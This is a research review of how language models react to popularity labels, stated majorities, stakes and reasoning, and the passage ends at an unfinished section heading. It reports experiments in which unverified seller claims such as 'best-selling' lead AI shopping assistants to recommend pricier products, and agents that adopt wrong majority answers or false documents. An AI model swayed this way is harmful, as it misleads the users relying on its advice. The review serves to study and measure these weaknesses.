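The rule fails for atomic numbers because light elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are common and well known. A model that used fame sensibly would give it some weight for countries and none for buildings, and would guess that the more famous of two elements has the lower atomic number.

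The balanced set removes these differences by making the more famous option correct exactly half the time for every quantity. A model can't detect this selection, so if it gives fame the weight appropriate for ordinary questions, it will look biased on the balanced set. A risk ratio above 1 for popularity therefore doesn't prove poor reasoning.

The stronger evidence of poor reasoning comes from the full set of questions, where the models' own numbers beat their direct answers even though fame was often useful. The odds calculation for votes shows how a model should combine fame with its numbers. If its numbers put a pair of countries in the right order 80% of the time, the odds that they are right are 4 to 1. Fame is right 68% of the time, which gives odds of about 2.1 to 1. When the two disagree, and assuming their errors are independent, the odds favor the numbers by about 1.9 to 1, so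 the model should still go with its numbers but be less sure of them.

### What a label is worth in money

Sellers can say outright that a product is popular. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such claims influence models acting as shopping assistants. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, added a sentence such as "A popular choice." to one description, and asked which product it would recommend. The model could answer only "Left" or "Right".

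If a model picks the labelled product every time, the label is strong, but the choice rate can't distinguish it from a much stronger or much weaker label that also wins every time. The researchers therefore raised the price of the labelled product in steps, up to 26% above the other one, until the model chose it only half the time. The premium at that point is the label's *price-equivalent*. For example, if the model picks the labelled product in 60% of trials at a 12% premium and in 20% at an 18% premium, a straight line between the two points crosses 50% at 13.5%, which is the price-equivalent.

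Models also prefer one position on the page to the other, so each product carried the label equally often, and the labelled product appeared equally often on the left and right. The main results come from GPT-4o and six pairs of headphones, with 144 trials at each price. The last column shows the price-equivalent in dollars for a $100 product.

| Sentence added to the description | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent | On $100 |
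|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 67% | 0.7% | $0.70 |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | 1.3% | $1.30 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% | $1.60 |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | 2.0% | $2.00 |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% | $12.90 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% | $19.80 |
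| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | 21.4% | $21.40 |

At equal prices, the last five sentences seem to have about the same effect. GPT-4o recommends even the pair with the serial number 99% of the time, because nothing else distinguishes it from the others. If the labelled headphones cost $110 and the others cost $100, the model usually rejects the pair with the serial number and the pair that is nearly sold out, but it still recommends the best-seller more often than not. At $115 it usually rejects the best-seller too, but not the "#1 best-selling model".

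A choice rate can even rank labels in the wrong order. When one product was described as kept by 9 out of 10 buyers and the other as returned by 1 out of 10, GPT-4o chose the positively described product in only 72% of trials at equal price. That is less often than it chose the product that was nearly sold out, yet it kept choosing the positively described product up to a price premium of 22.3%. Conformity rates based on switched answers have the same problem (see "Two ways to measure the pull of a stated majority").

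The price-equivalent of the four popularity sentences rises from 0.7% to 21.4%, with a large jump between 1,000 and 10,000 customers. The number of customers may not be the reason, since the stronger sentences also call the product a best-seller. The smaller number may also add no new information. In the published example prompt, both headphones already have 4,400 ratings, so a reader could assume that more than 1,000 people had bought each of them.

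### Older models and different prices

Most of the models that Buecheler and colleagues tested are well behind current ones. The exception is Jev, a recent model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The second column below shows how often each model chose the more expensive of two unlabeled products that differed only in price.

| Model | Chose the dearer product at +10% | "Best-selling", 10,000 customers | "#1 best-selling", 100,000 customers |
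|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1% | 1.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 18% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 13.4% | 15.1% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | over 110% | over 110% |
| Jev | 0% | 2.0% | 15.4% |

Nova Micro still preferred the best-seller when it cost more than twice as much. This is weak evidence that the label had a strong effect, because the model hardly responded to price. A label's price-equivalent is its strength divided by the model's sensitivity to price, so it can be high either because the label is strong or because the model is insensitive to price. Comparing labels within one model is therefore more reliable than comparing across models.

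The percentages are also rough. For the "best-selling" sentence, GPT-4o's price-equivalent ranged from 10% to over 26% across the six pairs of headphones, and from 10.2% to 17.7% across different wordings of the question. Claude Sonnet's overall figure was 1.8%, but its median across the pairs was 10%. GPT-4o's broad pattern was more consistent than the exact percentages. With coffee machines, the two strongest popularity claims were worth 15.0% and 21.4%.

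### The same labels for people and models

Nobody has measured what these labels are worth to people on the same scale. The best evidence for comparing models with people comes from *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* by Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025). They had 17 models visit two product pages in an online shop and put the better product in the cart. The models wrote down their thoughts before every action, unlike GPT-4o in the pricing experiment.

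The researchers tested ten labels on 50 pairs of real products with similar prices and ratings. Two of the labels were popularity cues, "This product is a best seller!" and "This product has been purchased by 50,000+ customers". The others included expert recommendations, special offers and warnings that a product was final sale. The researchers placed each label below the title of one product, the other, or neither. They then repeated the test with new pairs that had identical ratings, and again with those pairs at identical prices.

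Averaged over all the models, the best-seller label had the third-largest effect, after "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and a claim that the review site Wirecutter had made the product its top pick. The main results for individual models combine all ten labels. The table shows how many percentage points a label added to a product's chance of being chosen, for six of the models and for people. The last column shows the effect of having the higher rating in the original pairs.

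| | Label, original pairs | Label, same rating | Label, same rating and price | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 | 48.8 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 | 77.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 | 64.7 |
| People | 9.9 | – | – | 5.0 |

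The human figures come from 30 people recruited online. Each made 50 choices, and together they covered the same 1,500 combinations of original pairs and labels as the models. Most of the 9.9 points seem to come from the Wirecutter label, and little from the two popularity labels.

Cherep and colleagues conclude that the models were more biased than people in every respect they measured. For the labels, this is true of only eight of the 17 models. The labels had less effect on the other nine, including o3 and Llama 4 Maverick, than the 9.9 points measured for people. Several of the larger effects appeared only when the products had the same rating and price, and no people took part in that version.

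Models differ from people much more clearly in how they respond to ratings. A higher rating had a bigger effect on 16 of the 17 models than on people, and the effect on o4 Mini was 81.2 points. A rating is also a form of consensus cue because it averages the opinions of earlier buyers, so models that largely ignored a best-seller label could still rely heavily on what other customers thought.

The human baseline is less trustworthy than the models' results. People showed no reliable preference even for the cheaper or better-rated product, which would be strange for careful shoppers. They may have looked at features the experiment didn't vary, such as the product's design, or chosen without much thought. Either would make all the human effects look small.

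### Why labels matter most in close choices

A label affected GPT-5's choices much more when nothing else distinguished the products. On the same pairs, the effect grew from 21.7 to 53.3 points when the researchers also made the prices equal. GPT-5 seems to use the label only to settle choices that ratings and prices leave open.

Some of the increase is just arithmetic. Suppose a label multiplies the odds of choosing a product by four. If the model would otherwise choose the product half the time, the label raises this to 80%, a gain of 30 points. If the model would otherwise choose it 95% of the time, the label can only raise this to about 99%. The label is equally strong in both cases, but its effect is far easier to see when the choice is close.

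Newer models also respond most to context when choices are close. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard and a premium version of a product. The prompt presented the purchase either as enjoyable, such as a small treat, or as practical, such as a routine replacement. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the purchase was presented as enjoyable. Neither larger models nor written reasoning reliably reduced the effect.

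The experiment used no popularity labels, so it can't show whether a best-seller claim would influence these models as strongly as it influenced GPT-4o. A description of the purchase also gives the model information about what the buyer wants, so recommending a better jam for a treat is sensible. Similarly, when Cherep and colleagues mentioned in the prompt that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the labels had almost no effect on the six models in that test. When the prompt gives no preferences, a model has to decide what "the best product" means, and a label can help it decide.

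### When sales are evidence of quality

High sales are good evidence of a product's quality if the buyers knew something about it, chose independently of each other, and wanted the same things as the person now asking. Often at least one of these conditions fails. A product may sell well because it is cheap or heavily advertised. Shoppers who buy whatever is at the top of the list create an information cascade, in which thousands of sales reflect the judgement of a few early buyers. Headphones that suit most people may be wrong for someone who wants to record music.

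Ratings have some of the same weaknesses. Cherep and colleagues cite research from 2016 showing that customer ratings are often a poor match for objective tests of quality. One pair of headphones in their shop had a 70% rating based on two reviews. Yet many of the models treated a higher rating as nearly decisive, and a larger difference in ratings usually had little additional effect.

A price-equivalent can help show whether a label deserves its influence. Suppose one of two pairs of headphones is better, and the best-seller label is on the better pair two thirds of the time. Choosing the labelled pair over the other then gains the buyer, on average, a third of the difference in value between them (2/3 − 1/3). Paying $12.90 more is worthwhile only if the better pair is worth at least $38.70 more to the buyer, which is a lot for two $100 products with the same rating and nearly identical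 specifications. If the label is right only 55% of the time, the difference would have to be at least $129, more than the headphones cost.

The label in these experiments was also only a sentence in the product description, which a seller could write without proof. If shopping assistants will recommend a product at a 12.9% higher price because it is labeled a best-seller, every seller has a reason to add the label. As more sellers add it, the label becomes less useful for judging which product is better.

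## Whether raising the stakes weakens the pull of the majority

In the main experiment on people, raising the stakes made them follow the majority less when the task was easy but more when it was hard. The result for hard tasks goes against the plausible expectation that people, and perhaps language models, rely less on a majority when a mistake is more serious, such as helping to convict an innocent person rather than buying poor headphones.

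### Eyewitnesses with a prize for accuracy

Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, varied importance and difficulty separately in a modified version of Asch's experiment. Open Textbooks' *The Importance of the Task* (2016) describes the procedure. Each participant sat with two other students, both confederates of the experimenters. They saw a photo of one person, then a line-up of four people that included the same person, sometimes in different clothes. Each student called out the number of the person they recognised. On the trials that tested conformity, the confederates answered first and gave the same wrong number.

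The experimenters told some participants that the test was an important measure of eyewitness ability and that the most accurate participants would receive $20. They told the others that it was a pilot study and that their decisions mattered little. In the easy version, the first photo stayed up for 5 seconds and the line-up for 10. In the hard version, the photo stayed up for half a second and the line-up for one second.

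Baron and colleagues found that when the task was important, participants gave the confederates' wrong answer less often on easy trials and more often on hard ones. They found the increase on hard trials again in a second study, so it has more support than the decrease on easy trials.

The prize rewarded individual accuracy, unlike Deutsch and Gerard's theatre tickets, which gave a whole group a reason to agree. Participants gained nothing by agreeing with the confederates unless the confederates were right, so the instructions come much closer to changing only the stakes.

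Like the raw adoption rate, the conformity score included mistakes that participants would have made alone, so it overstated conformity more on hard trials than on easy ones. These mistakes don't explain why importance increased conformity on hard trials, because people who try harder should make fewer of them.

### Why importance works in both directions

In *When Eyewitnesses Talk*, Wright, Memon and colleagues explain the reversal by the two kinds of social influence. On easy trials, most participants knew which face was right, and those who conformed knowingly gave a wrong answer to avoid disagreeing. Raising the stakes gave them more reason to answer correctly. On hard trials, participants did not trust their own memory, so the more they wanted to be right, the more they relied on the others' answers.

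A formula that simplifies this account shows how one change can have opposite effects:

advantage of following = S + V × (g − p)

The advantage of following the group is S + V(g − p), where S is the social cost of disagreeing, V is the value of a correct answer, g is the probability that the group is right, and p is the probability that one's own answer is right. Suppose S is 1. A participant who saw the face clearly might put p at 0.95 and g at 0.03, in which case raising V from 1 to 5 changes the advantage of following from 0.08 to −3.6. A participant who had half a second might put p at 0.25 and g at 0.50, and the same change in V then raises the advantage from 1.25 to 2.25.

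The second pair of probabilities is reasonable. If three witnesses are each right 40% of the time, and otherwise pick one of the three wrong faces at random, two who agree are twice as likely to be right as a third who disagrees. But if the witnesses are equally reliable and usually right, the same calculation favours the pair even more strongly. The explanation of the easy trials therefore works only if participants trusted their own eyes more than the other students'.

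Effort may also have contributed. On an important easy trial, a participant could study the line-up for longer before answering. When the line-up was visible for only half a second, extra effort could add little. This fits the condition in theories of persuasion that more thinking helps only when it can settle the question.

Baron's participants answered aloud, so we can't tell from the hard trials alone whether they believed the confederates. Wright and colleagues cite their own 2008 experiment, in which people conformed strongly whether they answered in secret or in public, which supports informational influence when memories are uncertain. They also describe an error that spread despite very high stakes, during the investigation of the Oklahoma City bombing. Three employees were present when Timothy McVeigh rented the truck. Two thought he had been alone until they talked to a more confident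 colleague who remembered an accomplice. The FBI now thinks the "accomplice" was an innocent customer from the following day.

Under the formula, if S is zero, the group's answer is worth following whenever g is greater than p, whatever the value of V. A language model that aims only for the most likely answer should then choose the same option for a bet as for a medical emergency, so answers that don't change with the stated stakes aren't a sign of carelessness. Stakes should matter mainly when the model can check its answer first or decline to answer.

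### Choosing between two letters

In some experiments, no answer is correct and nothing depends on which one the model gives. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, put copies of a language model in groups and assigned half of each group the letter k as its opinion and the other half the letter z. At each step, they picked one agent at random and showed it a list of all the others, which the prompt called its friends, with the letter each supported. The agent then replied with the letter it would support. It had no memory and did not see its own previous choice. The researchers randomly swapped the letters' roles so that a preference for one letter would not look like conformity.

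The state of the group is a number m, the supporters of the first letter minus those of the second, divided by the size of the group. If 30 of 50 agents support k and 20 support z, m is (30 − 20) / 50 = 0.2. The probability that an agent chooses the first letter approximately follows this curve:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, which the rest of the formula converts to a probability. De Marzo and colleagues call the only parameter, β, the majority force. At β = 0, the agent ignores the others and chooses at random. As β grows, the agent becomes nearly certain to follow even a narrow majority. At β = 2, an agent in the 30–20 group chooses k with probability ½ × (tanh 0.4 + 1) = 0.69.

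At β = 1, an agent joins a 60% majority about 60% of the time, so on average a small majority neither grows nor shrinks. The majority grows when β is above 1, because agents join it more often than its share of the group, and gradually disappears when β is below 1, because they join it less often than that.

Physicists use the same curve to describe atoms in a magnet, which tend to align with each other. The curve fitted every model tested except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities.

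### Stronger models and larger groups

The more capable models followed the majority more. In groups of 50, agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 simulations, within an average of ten choices per agent. Agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never reached unanimity. All the models date from 2023 and 2024.

For most models, β fell as the group grew. Beyond a critical size, β was too low for the group to become unanimous in any reasonable time. De Marzo and colleagues define the critical size as the number of agents at which β equals half the natural logarithm of that number, so β can be calculated from each critical size. The last two columns below follow from their formulas.

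| Model | Critical group size | Majority force at that size | Chance of joining a 60% majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 | 71% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 | 80% |

In De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The paper gives a critical size of more than 1,000 for advanced models.

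The researchers compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 personal relationships, and conclude that the best models coordinate in larger groups than people do. The comparison is loose because nobody gave groups of people the same list of letters, and remembering 200 acquaintances is a different task from reading 200 lines.

The link with capability contrasts with the results for questions with correct answers, where the largest models were the least likely to adopt the majority's wrong answer. The two findings are compatible, because following others cannot make the answer worse when both letters are equally good.

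A model's own preference can also limit the majority's influence when no answer is correct. When the options were "yes" and "no" instead of letters, models strongly preferred "yes", and some agents chose it even when everyone else supported "no".

In an interview in Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo describes the setup as having "no stakes, no correct answer" and calls the result conformity in its purest form. He expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier. That is plausible if agents are rewarded for agreeing, but rewarding them for being right could instead weaken the majority's pull, as it did on Baron's easy trials. The experiment had no higher-stakes version, so it can't show whether the lack of stakes made the agents follow each other.

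Dolan also describes a follow-up preprint that replaced the letters with 100 pairs of opinions on topics such as environmental policy and social justice. The nine models' choices depended on both the majority and their own leanings. Groups of 50 agents often settled on a position that the same model would not have chosen alone. A few agents that stubbornly supported one side could switch the whole group to that side, and the group stayed there after they left. The majority still influenced the agents when the topics were more consequential, although discussing an important topic is different from being told that something depends on the answer.

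### A false document for a blog or a leaflet

In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) kept a misleading source the same and varied what the user wanted to do with it. They started with 86 MMLU-Pro questions in psychology, economics and health that each of five models could answer correctly at least 80% of the time. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. For each question, another model wrote a document supporting a plausible wrong answer, in the style of a social-media post, an encyclopedia entry or a scientific article.

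Luo and colleagues then asked the five models to use the document. In the low-stakes version, nobody in particular would rely on the result, as with a personal blog or notes. In the high-stakes version, the text would carry institutional or professional authority and reach a defined audience, as with an official leaflet. They expected a careful model to carry out fewer requests in the high-stakes version and to point out more often that the document conflicted with its own knowledge.

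Only Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 carried out fewer requests when the stakes were high. The other three models showed little or no difference. Overall, the models pointed out the conflict about equally often whether the stakes were high or low. However, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B were more likely to suggest an alternative when they refused a high-stakes request than when they refused a low-stakes one.

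The document's plausibility made a much larger difference than the stakes did. The models pointed out the conflict almost every time when the document was least plausible, but only about a quarter of the time when it was most plausible. They were therefore least likely to warn about the errors a reader would find hardest to spot, and higher stakes did little to change that.

These rates measure how often a model carries out the request, not how often it conforms. A model that complies may still correct the false claim, and GPT-5.4 did so more than any other model. A model that refuses may object to writing an official leaflet from a single source, whether or not it has noticed the error. Repeating the requests with an accurate document could separate caution about leaflets from caution about falsehoods. If high stakes reduce compliance equally for accurate and false documents, they make the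 model more reluctant but no better at resisting errors.

The low-stakes and high-stakes requests also differ in format, tone and readership, since one asks for a blog post and the other for a leaflet. A document that argues for its claim is also stronger than a bare "Most people chose B". When the researchers asked the same questions in multiple-choice form, with an encyclopedia-style document and no mention of stakes, the models chose the document's wrong answer more than half the time. Ravikiran and Vohra's majority sentence changed only 12.5% of correct answers, although they used different models and questions.

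### An internal signal for high stakes

A model can react to high stakes only if its internal activity distinguishes them from low ones. Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, looked for such a difference in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was already old by today's standards. They ran 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes prompts through it and recorded the activity at a middle layer, which is a long list of numbers for each prompt. Subtracting the low-stakes average from the high-stakes average gave a direction, v:

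v = average activity for high stakes − average activity for low stakes

They then added a multiple of v to the model's activity while it answered low-stakes prompts and subtracted it while it answered high-stakes ones. They report that adding it made the answers more cautious, that subtracting it made them more confident and directive, and that larger multiples had larger effects.

The published examples support this only weakly. When the prompt asked whether to go for a walk or do some stretching, adding v produced advice about the cost of a new laptop. The high-stakes prompts were about subjects such as investments, jobs and relationships, so v may partly encode those subjects. To test this, researchers could use high-stakes and low-stakes prompts on the same subject and compare v with random directions of the same length.

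More caution also doesn't imply more independence. A cautious model might double-check the majority's answer, adopt it as the safer option, or refuse to commit. In the same study, Cahyono and Subramanian found some evidence of the last reaction. They asked models for advice on 100 serious decisions, such as whether to leave a partner or flee a war. The possible answers ranged from "yes" to "no", with "need more information" in the middle. The researchers then challenged the models' answers with prompts such as "Most experts give a different answer. Would you like to change yours?" GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat often moved towards the middle when challenged, while o4-mini mostly kept its answers.

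That follow-up combines a consensus cue with high stakes but has no low-stakes version for comparison. The cue also doesn't include the experts' answer, and most of the decisions can't be marked right or wrong. Exam questions usually have no middle option, so an experiment based on one would not detect this kind of retreat unless the model could decline to answer.

In Bito and colleagues' imaginary meeting, the prospect of a performance review made most models follow the same majority more. But a review gives an employee a reason to please colleagues, and the vote had no correct answer. None of these experiments on models varies how serious the consequences of a wrong answer are when a stated majority supports that answer.

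### The experiment that would settle it

An experiment could fill this gap by crossing stakes, difficulty and the majority cue on the same questions. The sentence about stakes should change as little as possible. For example, every prompt could say that the person asking will lose money if the answer is wrong, with the amount set at $1 or $1,000,000. The wording, subject and audience then stay the same, and agreeing with the majority earns nothing. Promises of a reward to the model, threats and statements such as "this is very important" need separate tests, because a model may respond to their tone.

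Researchers should ask each question with both amounts, once without a cue and once with "Most people chose B", where B is always the same wrong option. They need the version without a cue at both levels because the stakes sentence may change accuracy. If a model answers more hard questions correctly when $1,000,000 is at stake, the high-stakes conformity rate will include questions that the low-stakes rate leaves out. Researchers can avoid this by using only questions that the model answers correctly without a cue at both levels.

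The questions should also include some that are hard because they require several steps and some that are hard because they ask for an obscure fact. Reasoning can help with the first kind but hardly with the second. Running each version with and without a chain of thought would show whether stakes have an effect only when the model can act on them.

The following conformity rates are invented, but they show why difficulty has to be part of the design.

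| | $1 at stake | $1,000,000 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Hard questions | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Average | 12.5% | 12.5% |

These rates follow the human pattern, yet an experiment that reported only the average would find that stakes have no effect.

The number of questions needed for one comparison follows from a standard formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

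The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell 12.5% from 7.5%, n is 7.85 × (0.109 + 0.069) / 0.0025, or about 560. With separate samples, each condition needs about 560 questions that the model answered correctly without the cue. At the 49% neutral accuracy in Ravikiran and Vohra's audit, getting that many takes about 1,140 questions per condition. Ten replies to each of 56 questions would not be enough, because replies to the same question tend to be similar.

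Using the same questions at both levels can reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose the model follows the majority only at low stakes on 7.5% of questions, only at high stakes on 2.5%, and at both levels on 5%. The overall rates are still 12.5% at low stakes and 7.5% at high stakes, but about 310 questions are enough, because most of them give the same result at both levels and add no noise to the comparison.

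To test whether difficulty changes the effect of stakes, researchers have to compare the effect on easy questions with the effect on hard ones. With separate samples and the invented rates above, in which the effect reverses completely, this takes about 340 questions in each of the four combinations of stakes and difficulty. If high stakes lowered conformity on easy questions by the same five points but had no effect on hard ones, it would take about 1,250 per combination. A study large enough to detect the reversal could therefore easily miss this weaker pattern.

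A final set of prompts should present the correct option as the majority's choice, using questions the model gets wrong when no majority is mentioned. If high stakes make the model reject wrong majorities more often but still accept correct ones, it has become better at telling them apart. If it rejects both more often, it has only become less likely to follow any majority.

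## Whether reasoning before answering removes the effect

Most of the conformity rates so far come from models that had to answer immediately. Many current models can write a chain of thought first, and developers train *reasoning models* to do this. Reasoning could weaken the majority's influence if models think longer about the questions that need it and if thinking leads them to their own answer. The chain of thought may not show whether the majority influenced the answer, because a model can follow a majority without mentioning it, or discuss it at length and then reject it.

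### Reasoning length and difficulty

Reasoning models tend to write more on harder problems, which also take people longer to solve. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes how Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested this in 2025. They gave people and models the same seven kinds of problem, timed the people and counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, while puzzles that require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids took the most.

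*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compares the number of tokens the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote with human response times. The correlation averaged 0.57 within each kind of problem and was 0.97 across the seven kinds, though the second figure rests on only seven averages. A correlation of 0.57 means that one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other (0.57² = 0.32), so many problems that slow people down don't make the model write much more.

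Long questions also take longer to read, which can inflate such correlations. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) adjusted for this statistically. In the experiment, 120 people and eight models read the beginning and end of a short story and chose the likelier of two explanations for what had happened in between. For the seven reasoning models, the adjusted correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model and wrote out its steps only because it was prompted to, had a correlation of 0.20. This was not reliably lower than DeepSeek-R1's 0.33, so the link between length and difficulty may not depend much on reasoning training.

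Human response time only indirectly measures how hard a question is for a model. *Think Fast* (2026) uses a more direct measure, the accuracy of models that answer without reasoning. Across 16 tasks, the rank correlation between this accuracy and the number of reasoning tokens was about −0.7 for o3-mini, the strongest of five models.

The comparison closest to a heuristic is in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks* (Davidson, 2025). People and three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) decided which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a policy on hateful language. The choice was easy when only one post contained a slur. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took 4.5 seconds longer (about 40% of the median time). The models also used more reasoning tokens on these pairs. The increase was 60%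 of the median for Gemini, 100% for o3 and 280% for Grok.

In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run when the choice included a default option, perhaps because it spent tokens evaluating the default. If a stated majority has a similar effect, it probably isn't the same kind of shortcut, which would lead models to write less.

The link between length and difficulty has exceptions:

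- In tasks with 50 invented words, o4-mini wrote more about the words that took people longer, but *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match between reasoning models and people.
- Critics cited by Hu and Wang found that a model wrote a lengthy chain of thought even for 2 + 2. Hu and Wang reply that models may have a minimum length for trivial questions and still write more as questions get harder. In their own arithmetic tests, the harder version of a problem produced more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons.
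- The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* covers a study with the reverse pattern, though its benchmark started from only 40 tasks and the researchers tested no proprietary models.
- Models that learned to reason by imitating another model's chains of thought match people less well. Hu and Wang cite a drop in the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.34.

Developers often let users choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning, but the setting may have little effect. When Hu and Wang switched two GPT-OSS models between low, medium and high effort, the models wrote about the same amount on arithmetic problems at every level, and their correlations with human response times hardly changed. Researchers who use this setting to test whether more reasoning reduces conformity therefore need to check that the models reasoned more at higher effort.

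### Conformity with and without reasoning

Soffer and colleagues repeated their text experiment but asked the model to explain its reasoning as well as give the answer. The average conformity rate, which again counts only questions the model answered correctly alone, fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. Reasoning also removed most of the influence of group labels.

| Wrong majority | Answer-only mode | With reasoning |
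|---|---|---|
| No group mentioned | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Own group, with one correct ally from the other group | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Other group, with one correct ally from the model's own group | 5.2% | 3.9% |

With reasoning, only the rate in the last row still differed reliably from the rate with no group mentioned. The arbitrary division into Blue and Green, taken alone, still had a small effect. The rate was 8.0% when the majority came from the model's own colour group and 4.8% when it came from the other.

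Part of the overall drop may come from the choice of questions. Reasoning made the models more accurate on their own, so fewer of the correct answers that entered the test were probably lucky guesses, which are the easiest to give up. The models were told to state their answer "with your reasoning", which lets them answer first and explain afterwards. Reasoning before answering could therefore have a larger benefit than these rates suggest.

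Reasoning did not reduce conformity in every case. In answer-only mode, the two smallest models almost stopped giving the wrong answer once it was outnumbered. When four of the seven participants were right, these models gave the wrong answer in only 3.5% of trials, compared with 9.9% when they reasoned first. Soffer and colleagues see the more gradual response to added allies as closer to weighing evidence. But some of these errors may be unrelated to the other participants, because a weak model can make a mistake in a logic puzzle and reach the wrong option by itself, and the conformity rate counts this as following the group.

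The models in this experiment also reasoned only because the prompt asked them to. Reasoning training might give more protection, but it does not make models immune to cues. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or information in the question's metadata. Averaged across the hints, MiniMax-M2.5 switched to the hinted option least often (20.2% of answers) and Qwen3.5-27B most often (44.6%). DeepSeek-R1 switched 41.2% of the time. These rates are not comparable with the 6.7% because they include questions the model had first answered wrongly, and because none of the hints was a majority opinion.

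In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, more reasoning made the strongest models less sensitive to how the options were presented. But with a default option present, GPT-5's reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium effort. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested current frontier models facing a majority, but they ran each model only on its default settings, so their experiment does not compare levels of reasoning.

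### When reasoning helps and when it only makes models stubborn

A lower conformity rate can mean that a model has become better at judging the group's answer, or that it now ignores it. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) separates these possibilities by measuring resistance and receptivity in 23 open-weight models. *Resistance* is the share of correct answers a model keeps when all its peers give the same wrong answer. *Receptivity* is the share of initially wrong answers it corrects when all its peers give the right answer.

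The study tested five instructions that told models how to deal with their peers but still required an immediate answer, such as one asking the model to reflect on its choice. Every instruction that reliably raised resistance also lowered receptivity. On MMLU, the reflection instruction raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. A model that must answer immediately has only its own first answer and its peers' answer to go on, so an instruction can make it favour one or the other but can't help it determine which is right.

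Step-by-step reasoning can supply new information when the answer can be derived. Hussain and Nielbo gave models up to 2,048 tokens to work through a question after seeing the peers' answers. They divided MMLU into subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and subjects that depend on recall. GPQA has very hard science questions, and SimpleQA has questions about obscure facts, with no answer options.

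| Change with reasoning, percentage points | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, derivable answers | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| MMLU, recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| GPQA | +4.7 | −10.0 |
| SimpleQA | +5.9 | −7.3 |

Results improved on both measures only in the MMLU subjects where answers can be derived. The changes in the recall subjects were small enough to be due to chance. Many GPQA answers can also be derived, but these models answered only 36.9% of the questions correctly on their own, and a model that fails to derive an answer has no good reason to reject its peers' answers.

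Hussain and Nielbo separated the two kinds of subject after seeing the pattern, which makes the result less certain. As a check, a person who knew nothing about the study sorted the subjects by the same written rule and agreed with their sorting on 56 of the 57.

Receptivity may rise because reasoning helps models solve more problems on their own, rather than because they make better use of peers. The researchers sorted questions by the answers that models gave without reasoning, so the ones a model got wrong include problems it could have solved with a few lines of working. If it solves one of these after its peers give the right answer, the result counts as receptivity even if the peers had no influence. Asking the models to reason through the same questions without peers would show how many they could correct alone.

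On GPQA, reasoning before answering can lose more correct answers than it saves. The models would answer about 369 of 1,000 questions correctly on their own. If the peers are wrong, reasoning saves 4.7% of those answers, or about 17. If the peers are right, the models correct about 63 fewer of the other 631 answers when they reason, a drop of 10 percentage points. Counting only these two changes, reasoning increases the number of correct answers on GPQA only if unanimous groups are wrong at least 78% of the time.

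### Detecting a cue the model doesn't mention

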